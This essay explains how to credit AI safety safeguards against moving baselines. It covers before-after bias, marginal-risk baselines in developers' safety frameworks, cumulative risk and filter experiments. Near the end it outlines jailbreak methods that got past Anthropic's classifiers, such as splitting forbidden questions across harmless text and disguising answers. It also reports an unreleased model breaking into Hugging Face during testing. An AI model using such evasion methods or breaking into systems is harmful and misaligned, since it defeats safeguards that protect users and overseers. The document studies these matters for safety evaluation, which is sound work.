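# Crediting AI safety interventions when the baseline keeps moving

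## What it means to credit a safeguard when risk is already changing

Crediting an AI safety intervention means estimating how much harm it prevented. The intervention may be a technical safeguard, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers, a company policy, or a law. The estimate compares the harm that occurred with the intervention in place to the harm that would have occurred over the same period without it. Nobody can observe the second quantity, called the counterfactual, so any claim that an intervention worked depends on a stand-in for it.

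The most convenient estimate of the harm that would have occurred without an intervention is the level of harm just before it started. This works well if harm would otherwise have stayed constant, but that is seldom a safe assumption in AI. Models improve, the number of users grows, competitors release products, and developers add safeguards for their own reasons. The counterfactual is then a moving baseline, because risk would rise or fall even without the intervention.

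### The effect of an intervention

The definition of an effect comes from the potential-outcomes model, which the statistician Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s and Holland (1986) presented in simplified form in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. In this model, a unit, such as a person, a household or a piece of laboratory equipment, could receive either of two treatments. It has a potential outcome under each, and the causal effect is the difference between them. Only one of these outcomes ever occurs. If a pupil spends a year on a new arithmetic course, we can observe their test score at the end, but not the score they would have got after the ordinary course. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

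For an AI safeguard the unit might be a model, a company or a whole country. Let Y₁ be the number of harmful events with the safeguard and Y₀ the number without it, and let "after" stand for the period in which the safeguard is running. Then

effect = Y₁(after) − Y₀(after)

A negative effect means the safeguard prevented harm. Both terms refer to the same period, so this is a with-without comparison. Good incident records can supply Y₁(after), but no record contains Y₀(after) because the safeguard was running throughout.

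Software offers a partial way round the problem. An engineer can get a good estimate of what a filter does to a model's answer by sending the same prompt twice, once with the filter and once without, and comparing the answers. Holland discussed a simple case of this kind, in which flicking a light switch appears to reveal both outcomes. The inference holds only if the light behaves steadily, and someone who had just watched it flicker for no reason would trust it less. Replaying a prompt cannot show what the user would have done next, which might be to rephrase the request, open a competitor's chatbot or give up. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), a study of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), identifies the same difficulty inside a single task, where the effect of an audit depends on the context and on what the agent does afterwards.

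### What a before-after comparison measures

A before-after comparison puts Y₀(before), the harm in the period before the safeguard, in the place of Y₀(after). Adding and subtracting Y₀(after) shows what the result contains:

Y₁(after) − Y₀(before) = [Y₁(after) − Y₀(after)] + [Y₀(after) − Y₀(before)]

The first bracket is the true effect, and the second is the change that would have happened anyway, which is all of the bias. The bias is zero only if harm without the safeguard would have stayed at its old level, a condition Holland called temporal stability.

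Suppose a chatbot produces 100 harmful events in the year before a safeguard and 120 in the year after, but growing use would have raised the total to 180 without the safeguard. A before-after comparison would show 20 more events, even though the safeguard prevented 60 (180 − 120). Now suppose instead that events fall from 100 to 60, but would have fallen to 70 anyway because the developer was about to ship a better model. A before-after comparison would suggest that the safeguard prevented 40 events, when it prevented only 10.

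| | Before | After, with safeguard | After, without it | Before-after reading | Change that would have happened anyway | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising risk | 100 | 120 | 180 | +20 | +80 | −60 |
| Falling risk | 100 | 60 | 70 | −40 | −30 | −10 |

If underlying risk rises by more than the safeguard reduces it, the comparison will make the safeguard appear to have increased risk. When underlying risk is falling, the error is harder to notice because the direction of the effect is right, and few people at the company will have a reason to question a 40% drop.

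The World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice*, a handbook for people who assess development programmes, calls before-after comparisons "counterfeit" estimates of the counterfactual. In its example, a loan scheme helps farmers buy fertiliser, and rice yields rise from 1,000 to 1,100 kilograms per hectare, an apparent gain of 100. If a drought struck in the year the scheme began, yields without the loans would have fallen below 1,000, so the true gain is larger than 100. If growing conditions improved, yields would have risen even without the loans, so the true gain is smaller.

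Another example from the handbook, an imaginary health-insurance subsidy, shows how a moving baseline can change whether a program meets its target. The government will extend the scheme only if it brings yearly health spending per person at least $9 below what poor households would have spent without it. Among households that enrolled, spending fell from $14.4 to $7.8, a drop of only $6.6. But if spending would have risen to $16.8 without the scheme, the true reduction is $9 and the scheme passes. Similarly, a regulator that requires a safeguard to halve some harm has to specify whether that means half the earlier level or half the level expected without the safeguard.

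### What belongs in the world without the safeguard

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, calls the counterfactual "business as usual". This includes whatever people and organisations would do to pursue their own goals if the government did not intervene, so it "does not mean doing nothing". An appraiser of an industrial subsidy, for instance, has to subtract the growth that market trends would have brought anyway, which the manual calls deadweight. What remains is additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the intervention.

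Carbon markets make additionality a condition of payment. The UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) standard *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies* requires a project that cuts emissions to go beyond what the law already requires, and to show that it would not have gone ahead without the incentive from the credits. It also excludes projects that lock in polluting technology. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not claim credit for voluntarily promising to run a filter that the law already required it to run.

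Whoever writes the counterfactual can make the intervention look better than it is. The *Green Book* warns that overstating the costs and risks of business as usual makes government action look unduly attractive, and understating them does the reverse. For the same reason, a lab that wants credit for a safeguard has an incentive to overstate the risk without it.

The credit a safeguard receives can also depend on which plausible alternative it is compared with. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, describes an experiment on loneliness in which people spent 15 minutes talking to the language model GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount among those who talked to the model and those who talked to the stranger, but did not fall in the other two groups. The chatbot therefore reduced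 loneliness relative to YouTube and made no detectable difference relative to a stranger. Tappin finds the same ambiguity in the EU's AI Act, which prohibits certain manipulative systems that lead people to decisions they "would not have otherwise taken", but does not specify what "otherwise" refers to. Assessing a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to a stated baseline, requires the same choice of comparison as crediting a safeguard.

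### What moves the baseline in AI

The number of users is the easiest influence to measure. It is one measure of exposure, the number of opportunities for harm, which analysts may also count in conversations or miles driven. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives ChatGPT 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 300 million a year later. *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (eWeek, 2026) puts the figure at around 900 million in February 2026. *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*, published by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ on 29 September 2026, reports OpenAI's newer count of 1.2 billion. A safeguard that started in late February would have had to cut harm per user by a quarter by late September just to keep total harm from rising.

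Changes in an AI system's capabilities can make each use of it more or less harmful. Tappin points out that most experiments on whether chatbots leave people better informed used versions of ChatGPT from a year or two earlier, and that developers have since built internet search into their products. If search made the answers more accurate, a rule against misinformation that took effect over the same period would seem to have worked even if nobody followed it.

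Falling costs let people who cause harm do more on the same budget. A fraudster who spends $500 a month on AI-written messages can send ten times as many once the price per message drops to a tenth, with no change in skill or intent.

Rivals' releases matter because a safeguard usually covers one company's products. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell from around 80% to around 60% over 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, total use rose sharply and Google added its Gemini model to its search engine. A restriction that applied only to ChatGPT would have covered a shrinking share of the market, and ChatGPT users would have had more alternatives.

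Developers also adopt safeguards that no outsider asked for. In October 2025, OpenAI published figures on how its successive models handled difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues used these figures to estimate the share of undesired answers from ChatGPT's default model: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. If a law on chatbots and self-harm had taken effect on 1 August 2025, it would have coincided with a two-thirds drop that came from a change of model. How much of the drop belongs in the law's counterfactual depends on whether OpenAI would have made those improvements without lawsuits and press attention, which is harder to determine.

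Attackers also adapt. *Generative AI (GAI)*, from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, reports that when a child refuses to send an explicit image, some offenders now fabricate one with AI and use it for blackmail. Refusing no longer reliably denies the offender material for the threat. A school programme could therefore be as effective as ever at getting children to refuse and still prevent less blackmail than before.

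Changes in reporting practices can change the number of reports even when the amount of harm stays the same. NCMEC's tipline received 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon AI Services filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and those contained nothing that investigators could act on. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains the 380,000 that Amazon filed in the first half of 2025. Amazon had scanned the training data for its models and found matches with a database of known abuse images. By its own account, none of the reported material was AI-generated, and it had set the scan so broadly that many matches were false. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for different reasons, and for six months journalists and legislators took the total as evidence of a surge in AI-made images. Amazon's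 scan was itself a safeguard, but a before-after comparison of tipline reports would have attributed an increase in abuse to it.

### Risk and the things that stand in for it

Recorded incidents are therefore a proxy for harm, and Mengesha and colleagues identify three factors that a raw count mixes together. In the simplest form,

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that get reported

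A safeguard normally aims to reduce how dangerous each use is, but the count of reported incidents also depends on exposure and on the share of incidents that are reported. If exposure triples and the reported share doubles, the count rises sixfold with no change in how dangerous each use is. For deliberate attacks, it may not be possible to separate these factors, because attackers do not disclose what they try and failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

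Blocked requests are a more misleading proxy, because their number rises when behaviour gets worse. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) separates what agents attempt from what they manage to do with guardrails in place. In one test condition, the model Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. Anyone who counted only completed violations would credit the model with restraint that was due to the guardrail. The number of blocks is also misleading on its own, since it would halve if the model attempted half as many violations, even if the guardrail worked equally well.

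Test scores are an even less direct measure of harm. They reflect a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, and *Knowing When to Intervene* rejects static benchmarks as a guide to the value of auditing an agent in deployment. A safeguard can raise a score without affecting anyone if the questions don't resemble what people ask or if the people who intend harm use another model.

Even with a sound measure of harm, the rate of harm can fall while the total rises. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm Americans had with chatbots, and in how many the chatbot responded badly, by encouraging the user or failing to discourage them. They applied OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent to the estimated number of US users of all chatbots, then multiplied by the share of bad responses. The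 estimated number of conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, but the number of people who got one probably grew.

These figures follow the same pattern as the example of rising risk. A before-after comparison shows 1.6 million more bad responses. Had the rate stayed at 60%, 12 million conversations would have produced 7.2 million bad responses, so the improvement would be credited with preventing 3.2 million. This estimate assumes that nothing else would have lowered the rate and that better answers did not attract more such conversations. The inputs are also rough. OpenAI's percentages come from deliberately challenging conversations, so the totals are likely too high, and the estimate applies one company's figures to all the others. Mengesha and colleagues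 gave a 59% probability to their own interpretation of the trend, which is that exposure is rising while harm per conversation is falling.

A growing baseline also inflates a safeguard's credit when that credit is measured by the number of harms prevented. A filter that stops a third of harmful events prevents about 33 in a year when there would have been 100, and 60 the next year when there would have been 180, even though the filter is no better. A company that reports only the number of harms prevented will appear to improve for as long as its product spreads.

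### Harm that moves, and behaviour that changes early

Displacement is harm that moves to another model, platform or place instead of being prevented. If a filter removes 60 harmful events from one chatbot and 25 of them reappear on a competitor's, the company can truthfully report a reduction of 60 on its own product, but the total has fallen by only 35. The result depends on whether the analysis covers one product or society as a whole, so claims about each need different counterfactuals.

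Anticipation is a change in behaviour before an intervention formally starts. Suppose developers learn that a law is coming and reduce harmful events from 100 to 80 in the months before it takes effect, and the number then stays at 80. A comparison that begins on the law's first day shows no effect. That result is correct if the developers would have acted anyway, but if they acted only because of the law, its effect is 20 fewer events.

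### Stand-ins for the missing number

Holland distinguished two ways of coping with an unobservable counterfactual. The scientific solution assumes that a unit's earlier behaviour shows what it would do now. The statistical solution uses other units to estimate an average effect over many, rather than the effect on any single unit. Both rest on assumptions that no data can fully test. Each kind of evidence available for AI safeguards relies on one or both of these solutions.

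| Kind of evidence | Stand-in for the counterfactual | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents | A baseline that the company or regulator names | The named baseline resembles what would have happened |
| Randomised experiments | A control group chosen by lot | The groups do not affect each other, and the test resembles real use |
| Before-after comparisons | The same unit at an earlier time | Risk would have stayed level |
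| Difference-in-differences | The earlier level plus the change in an untreated group | Parallel trends: both groups would have changed alike |
| Synthetic controls | A weighted mix of untreated units | The mix would have kept tracking the treated unit |
| Forecasts and models | A projection | The projection includes whatever else moves risk |

Randomisation gives the strongest grounds for crediting a safeguard with an effect, because chance alone decides who gets the treatment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines a randomised trial in AI as one that randomly assigns people to different conditions of AI access and measures the effect on their behaviour, performance or wellbeing. Few laws or company-wide policies begin with random assignment.

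Without randomisation, the obvious control group is those who did not adopt the safeguard, but the World Bank handbook classes this comparison as counterfeit too when participants chose for themselves. (The handbook calls it "with-and-without", but it is not a with-without comparison in the sense of a comparison with the true counterfactual.) A lab that volunteers for an outside audit may already be more careful than one that declines, so it might have had fewer incidents anyway. Under the handbook's conditions, a comparison group must be one that would match the treated group without the programme, would respond to the programme in the same way, and is exposed to the same other interventions during the study. AI companies will often fail the last condition because they tend to change several safeguards at once, with overlapping effects.

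## Which baseline company policies and regulators use

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities each company tests its models for and the protections it will add once a model has them. These frameworks are the closest most companies come to stating a counterfactual in advance. Companies often judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline.

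*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), contrasts this with absolute risk, the total amount of risk. Absolute risk is harder to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. A company can run an uplift trial to test whether people do better at a task with its model than with other tools, without knowing how likely anyone is to attempt an attack.

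The brief describes four possible baselines: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose that 60% of novices can plan a difficult laboratory procedure correctly with a new model's help. The new model adds 40 percentage points if 20% could do it with the tools of 2023, 5 points if 55% could with the company's previous model, and 2 points if 58% could with a competitor's. If human experts succeed 70% of the time, the company could also report that novices with the new model still do worse than experts.

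Any limit on added risk therefore needs a stated starting point. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a cap on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. If a similar cap of 10 points applied to the laboratory task, the new model would exceed it when compared with the tools of 2023, but not when compared with either of the other models.

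*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The "pre-AI" label is loose, since the paper's example is a world with 2023-level technology and ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The more important difference is that a pre-AI baseline stays fixed, while a post-AI baseline can move with every release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar distinction between "static historical standards" and assessments of the risk a model adds. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which type they use.

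### What the current frameworks compare models with

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these references are slight. Amazon, for example, asks whether a model gives more help than "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other models. Microsoft explicitly includes open-weight models, which anyone can download.

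Meta's framework of February 2025 has the most demanding test. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means if two equally capable models were available, neither would be critical, because an attacker could use the other.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published new documents since the review, and Anthropic's policy has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. That version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor's conduct only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, the policy more broadly allowed Anthropic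 to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still presented the policy as a commitment to keep "risks below acceptable levels".

Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, current version from July) explains that no single company can guarantee an acceptable level of risk, because the overall risk depends on several developers. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not.

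The new policy also adds conditions on marginal-risk arguments. If Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk is high but justifies going ahead partly because its own systems add relatively little, it must report how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument is a major factor in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited.

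Anthropic also uses a fixed date for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold concerns work for which a well-funded team would "otherwise" have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". Tappin found that the EU's AI Act lacks this kind of definition.

Another of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, shows how much can depend on a moving baseline. One sign of such automation would be a doubling in the rate of progress. Anthropic requires the new rate to be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose AI systems improved ninefold a year before AI tools were used, on some measure of effective scale. Without the tools, progress would now have slowed to threefold a year,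 but the tools keep it at ninefold. They have doubled the rate, since two years at threefold also make ninefold, but the threshold has not been crossed because progress is no faster than before.

Anthropic clarified this in July 2026. The threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and the company argues that a steady pace may well stay steady. Comparing with the earlier pace is a reasonable basis for an alarm, but in this example it would put AI's contribution to research at zero.

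OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline in different documents. The marginal risk section of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements if it rigorously confirms that this has happened and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information supporting its claim to be more protective.

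OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU rules, uses a baseline with a fixed date for biological and chemical threats. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited access to "tools available in 2021". Those tools do not include ChatGPT, which is part of Anthropic's 2023 comparison, so the same model could appear to add more risk by OpenAI's standard than by Anthropic's. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

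The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The revision could change or remove the framework's section on competitors. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

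Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows comparisons with other developers. When Google decides whether to release a model that could be misused, it may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well protected they are. It reasons that if similar models have few protections, the marginal risk from its own release is probably low. For models that could automate AI research, Google does not include other companies' models in its examples of what it considers when judging deployment protections. For both kinds of danger, it allows such comparisons when judging whether it protects a model's files well enough against theft.

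### How the baseline changes a safeguard's credit

Suppose criminals would carry out 10 successful attacks in a year without AI. A company is about to release a model that could help them, with a filter that blocks most requests for such help. The table gives invented figures for two situations.

| | No other capable model is available | A competitor's unprotected model is available |
|---|---|---|
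| Attacks if the company releases nothing | 10 | 50 |
| Attacks if it releases the model without the filter | 50 | 54 |
| Attacks if it releases the model with the filter | 12 | 51 |
| Attacks added by the filtered model | 2 | 1 |
| Attacks prevented by the filter | 38 | 3 |

The filter works equally well in both situations. It prevents 38 attacks when no other capable model is available, because the people it turns away have no good alternative. When the competitor's model is available, most of them use it instead, and the filter prevents only 3 attacks.

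A pre-AI baseline gives 38, which is useful for judging how well the filter would work if every capable model had one. If the competitor's model is available, the with-without comparison gives 3, so the company can claim to have prevented only 3.

A company could make both its model and its filter look good by switching between baselines. It could report that the model adds only 1 attack, using a post-AI baseline, and that the filter prevents 38, using a pre-AI one. The two figures could not come from the same year. Readers can catch this by checking whether both calculations include the same competitors' models.

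### The argument for matching a competitor

The companies' case rests on measuring a safeguard's effect against what would happen without it. If an equally capable, unprotected model is already available, a safeguard prevents little harm, however well it works, but the company still pays for it and legitimate users still face refusals. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing they require. If a safeguard prevents 3 attacks and spending the same money on detecting attacks would prevent 10, insisting on the safeguard leaves people less safe.

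Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses to improve its protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The careful developer may also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. A unilateral pause could therefore increase the total risk. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

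Williams and colleagues accept that the basic reasoning seems sensible, and they compare it to virus research, where one more laboratory may add relatively little risk if several already work with a virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, and Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

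European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. As transport becomes safer, the standard becomes stricter. Comparing a new AI model with the most dangerous one available can have the opposite effect, because the standard loosens whenever someone releases a more dangerous model.

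### What a company would need to know

Williams and colleagues say that before a company can rely on this argument, it must establish that the competitor's model has passed a danger threshold, that the model lacks equivalent protections, and that lowering the company's own protections would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies find it difficult to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. To assess a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on methods it cannot compare with its own. Companies have sometimes evaluated each other's models, which helps, but a company that overestimated a competitor's capabilities would still have a false reason to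 relax its own protections.

Protections are also hard to see from outside. A developer may keep them secret so that attackers cannot study them, and some operate before deployment, so users would not notice them. Two developers can also achieve the same result by different methods, so a company that looked only for its own type of filter might wrongly conclude that a competitor had no protection.

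Commercial pressure makes companies more likely to err in their own favour. A team that wants to release a model has an incentive to believe that its competitor's safeguards are weak.

The current policies handle this uncertainty differently. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a competitor lacks comparable safeguards before relaxing its own, so its protections stay in place if it cannot find out. Anthropic has committed to delay developing or deploying the most capable models in two situations that depend on competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and these commitments do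 not then require it to wait, although it says it would still strongly consider pausing.

### When the total risk stays the same

Even with perfect information, the argument works only for some kinds of harm. It is strongest for deliberate misuse, where a determined person can choose between models. Williams and colleagues argue that the total risk stays the same only if malicious users know about the unprotected model and can easily switch to it. Many might not know about it, and someone planning an attack might give up when a famous chatbot refuses, even though a less familiar model would have helped. An open-weight model can also be harder to use than a chatbot because it may require suitable hardware and some technical skill.

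Attackers must also gain nothing from combining the two models. If one is good at planning and the other at writing code, removing the protections from both could enable attacks that neither would enable alone.

The argument is much weaker for harm to a chatbot's own users. Suppose people have a million conversations about self-harm with a chatbot that responds badly in 40% of them without a safeguard and in 10% with it. The safeguard prevents 300,000 bad responses. A competitor's chatbot may respond badly as often as the first would without its safeguard, but the first chatbot's users are not looking for the most harmful model available. Unless the safeguard drives some of them to the competitor, it should be credited with preventing all 300,000.

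Risks from models that escape human control can also add up across developers. Williams and colleagues suggest that if one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could double the probability. If the chances are independent, the combined probability is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, and with ten such models it is about 9.6%. Making one of the ten safe would lower the total by 0.91 percentage points, almost as much as the 1 point if it were the only model. Interactions between models could raise the risk further, for instance if escaped systems exchanged code.

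*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should naively be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A comment on the post offers a counterexample in which each developer is very likely to cause a disaster. Each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making it safe enough by then. The first to build it determines the outcome. The probability of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three, so the third developer adds less than 3 percentage points.

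In this example, the third developer adds only 2.88 points to an enormous risk. It could correctly say that withdrawing alone would make little difference, but if all three withdrew, the risk would disappear. The commenter acknowledges that the calculation ignores the possibility that developers could coordinate. That possibility is the main reason not to let each developer's marginal risk decide what the industry should do.

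### How small increases accumulate

A post-AI baseline can also allow risk to grow over time without any single release appearing dangerous. Suppose developers accept a model if it adds no more than 5% to the last accepted level of risk. If every release uses the full allowance, the risk after n releases is

risk after n releases = starting risk × 1.05ⁿ

After fourteen releases, the risk is 1.98 times its starting level, and after fifteen it is 2.08 times. Five companies that each released three models a year would therefore more than double the risk within a year. After thirty releases, it would be more than four times its starting level. A rule that instead measured the 5% from a fixed starting level would cap the risk at 1.05 times that level, however many models the companies released.

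Imprecise tests could make the increases even harder to notice. A company whose evaluation cannot distinguish a 5% increase from no increase could report fifteen times in a row that it had found no added risk.

Each decision can still look reasonable when the company makes it. Refusing the fifteenth release would leave the risk at 1.98 times its starting level instead of 2.08, so the company could argue that refusing would achieve little. Alaga and Chen warn that a shift toward post-AI baselines could make each model appear safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers specify which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

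Protections can also weaken suddenly. Williams and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which one developer abandons its safeguards and others follow to stay competitive. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer limits how far it could follow, because it could not become the least careful company. But if every company adopted the same rule, they could still respond to one careless developer by weakening their safeguards to just above its level.

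Comparing a model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, can show how far risk has risen, but it becomes a poor guide to what one company can prevent now that many other models exist. A developer therefore needs a fixed baseline to judge whether the total risk is acceptable, and a current one to judge how much its own decision would change that risk.

### What regulators ask for

Developers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Williams and colleagues, the Code appears to let companies assess security risks relative to open models. This makes some sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model no more capable than one anyone can download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may use the same comparison for safety risks, which include the harm a model can do through ordinary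 use.

Guidance on public policy instead uses a projection of what would happen without the policy as the baseline. The US government's Circular A-4, the European Commission's Better Regulation guidelines and the UK's Magenta Book all take this approach, which is similar to "business as usual" in the *Green Book*. Neither the tools of 2021 nor a competitor's current model provides such a projection. A regulator that wanted to require misuse filters for the next two years would have to project which filters companies would have run anyway, which models they would have released, and when open models would catch up.

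The projection would also have to account for how companies react to each other. If one company weakens its protections, its model becomes part of the post-AI baseline that other companies use. A company that compares itself with today's models leaves out how its decision affects what competitors do next.

Courts may not accept a small marginal contribution as an excuse. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable for failing to protect the worker. The authors suggest that AI companies could face similar claims, especially if they had recognised a risk, added a safeguard and later weakened it because of a competitor.

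A regulator can also achieve more than a single company can alone, because it can require protections from several developers at once. In the earlier example, there would be 54 attacks if both companies released unprotected models. Suppose filters on both models would reduce that to 13. A law requiring both filters would then prevent 41 attacks, provided neither company would have added one without the law. A filter on only one model, whether voluntary or required by law, would prevent 3.

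## Experiments with and without a safeguard

A company that names a baseline still has to guess what would have happened without its safeguard. Researchers can instead measure this with an experiment in which they give the safeguard to one group, the treatment arm, and withhold it from another, the control arm, over the same period.

### Why both arms need the same date

In the chatbot example, harmful events would have risen from 100 to 180 a year without the safeguard, but rose only to 120 with it. If the developer had switched the safeguard on for a random half of its users, that half would have produced about 60 events and the other half about 90. Doubling the difference of 30 to cover all users gives the true effect, 60 events prevented. The developer would not need to know why risk was rising, or even that it was rising, because growing use, better models and new competitors would have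 affected both halves alike.

Random assignment keeps careful users from ending up mostly in one arm, but the arms can still differ slightly by chance. A confidence interval shows how large an error chance could plausibly cause.

Developers can test a training method by making two copies of a model and training only one of them with the method. They then run both through the same tests. They don't need random assignment because the copies start out identical.

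Live experiments are harder for safeguards against serious misuse. An attacker who meets a filter on one account could open another account that doesn't have it. The filter would then appear to have prevented harm that had only moved to the control group. Few developers would turn off a weapons filter for half their users anyway. They test such filters in private, where they count the model's harmful answers but don't measure the harm that would result.

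### Switching a filter on and off

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that read a user's prompt and the model's answer, and stop the exchange if either breaks a written set of rules. They defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sent the same jailbreaks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the filters on and off. The jailbreaks asked about chemical weapons, and the team had discarded any that failed even against a model without safety training. The 5,681 attempts in the test set used techniques absent from the filters' training data. The filters cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%.

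The same kind of comparison also measures the filters' drawbacks. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points. They increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In a test on an earlier prototype, filters cut the rate of harmful answers by about 13.5 percentage points, compared with more than 81 in the chemical weapons test. Anthropic had paid outsiders to attack the prototype, and the team replayed a random tenth of the attackers' prompts against several versions of the model. About 16% of the prompts drew harmful answers from a model without safety training, and about 14% from one with it. Adding a filter on prompts cut the rate to 2%, and filtering answers too cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because the attackers had reworded their questions to get past the filters, often so heavily that even an unprotected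 model gave nothing harmful.

As a proportion of the rate without filters, however, the reduction was roughly 95% in both tests. A proportion may therefore carry over to new attacks better than a difference in percentage points, which depends on how many attacks would have worked without the filters. Two tests of different filters are thin evidence for that, and the prototype was too strict to sell because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The team also added the protections in a fixed order instead of testing every combination, so the results cannot show what the filters would do without safety training.

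About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the prototype for prizes of up to $15,000. None got it to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But there was no control arm in which people attacked an unprotected model on the same terms, so the hours do not show how much time the filters added. Randomly assigning participants to the two versions would have shown this.

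Anthropic's researchers later found two ways round filters of this type. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question among harmless pieces of text and have the model reassemble it, or have the model disguise its answer so that a filter checking only the answer would not detect it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with filters that check each answer together with its question. The researchers compared four systems by how often attackers found a serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

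| System | Model it protected | Attack queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
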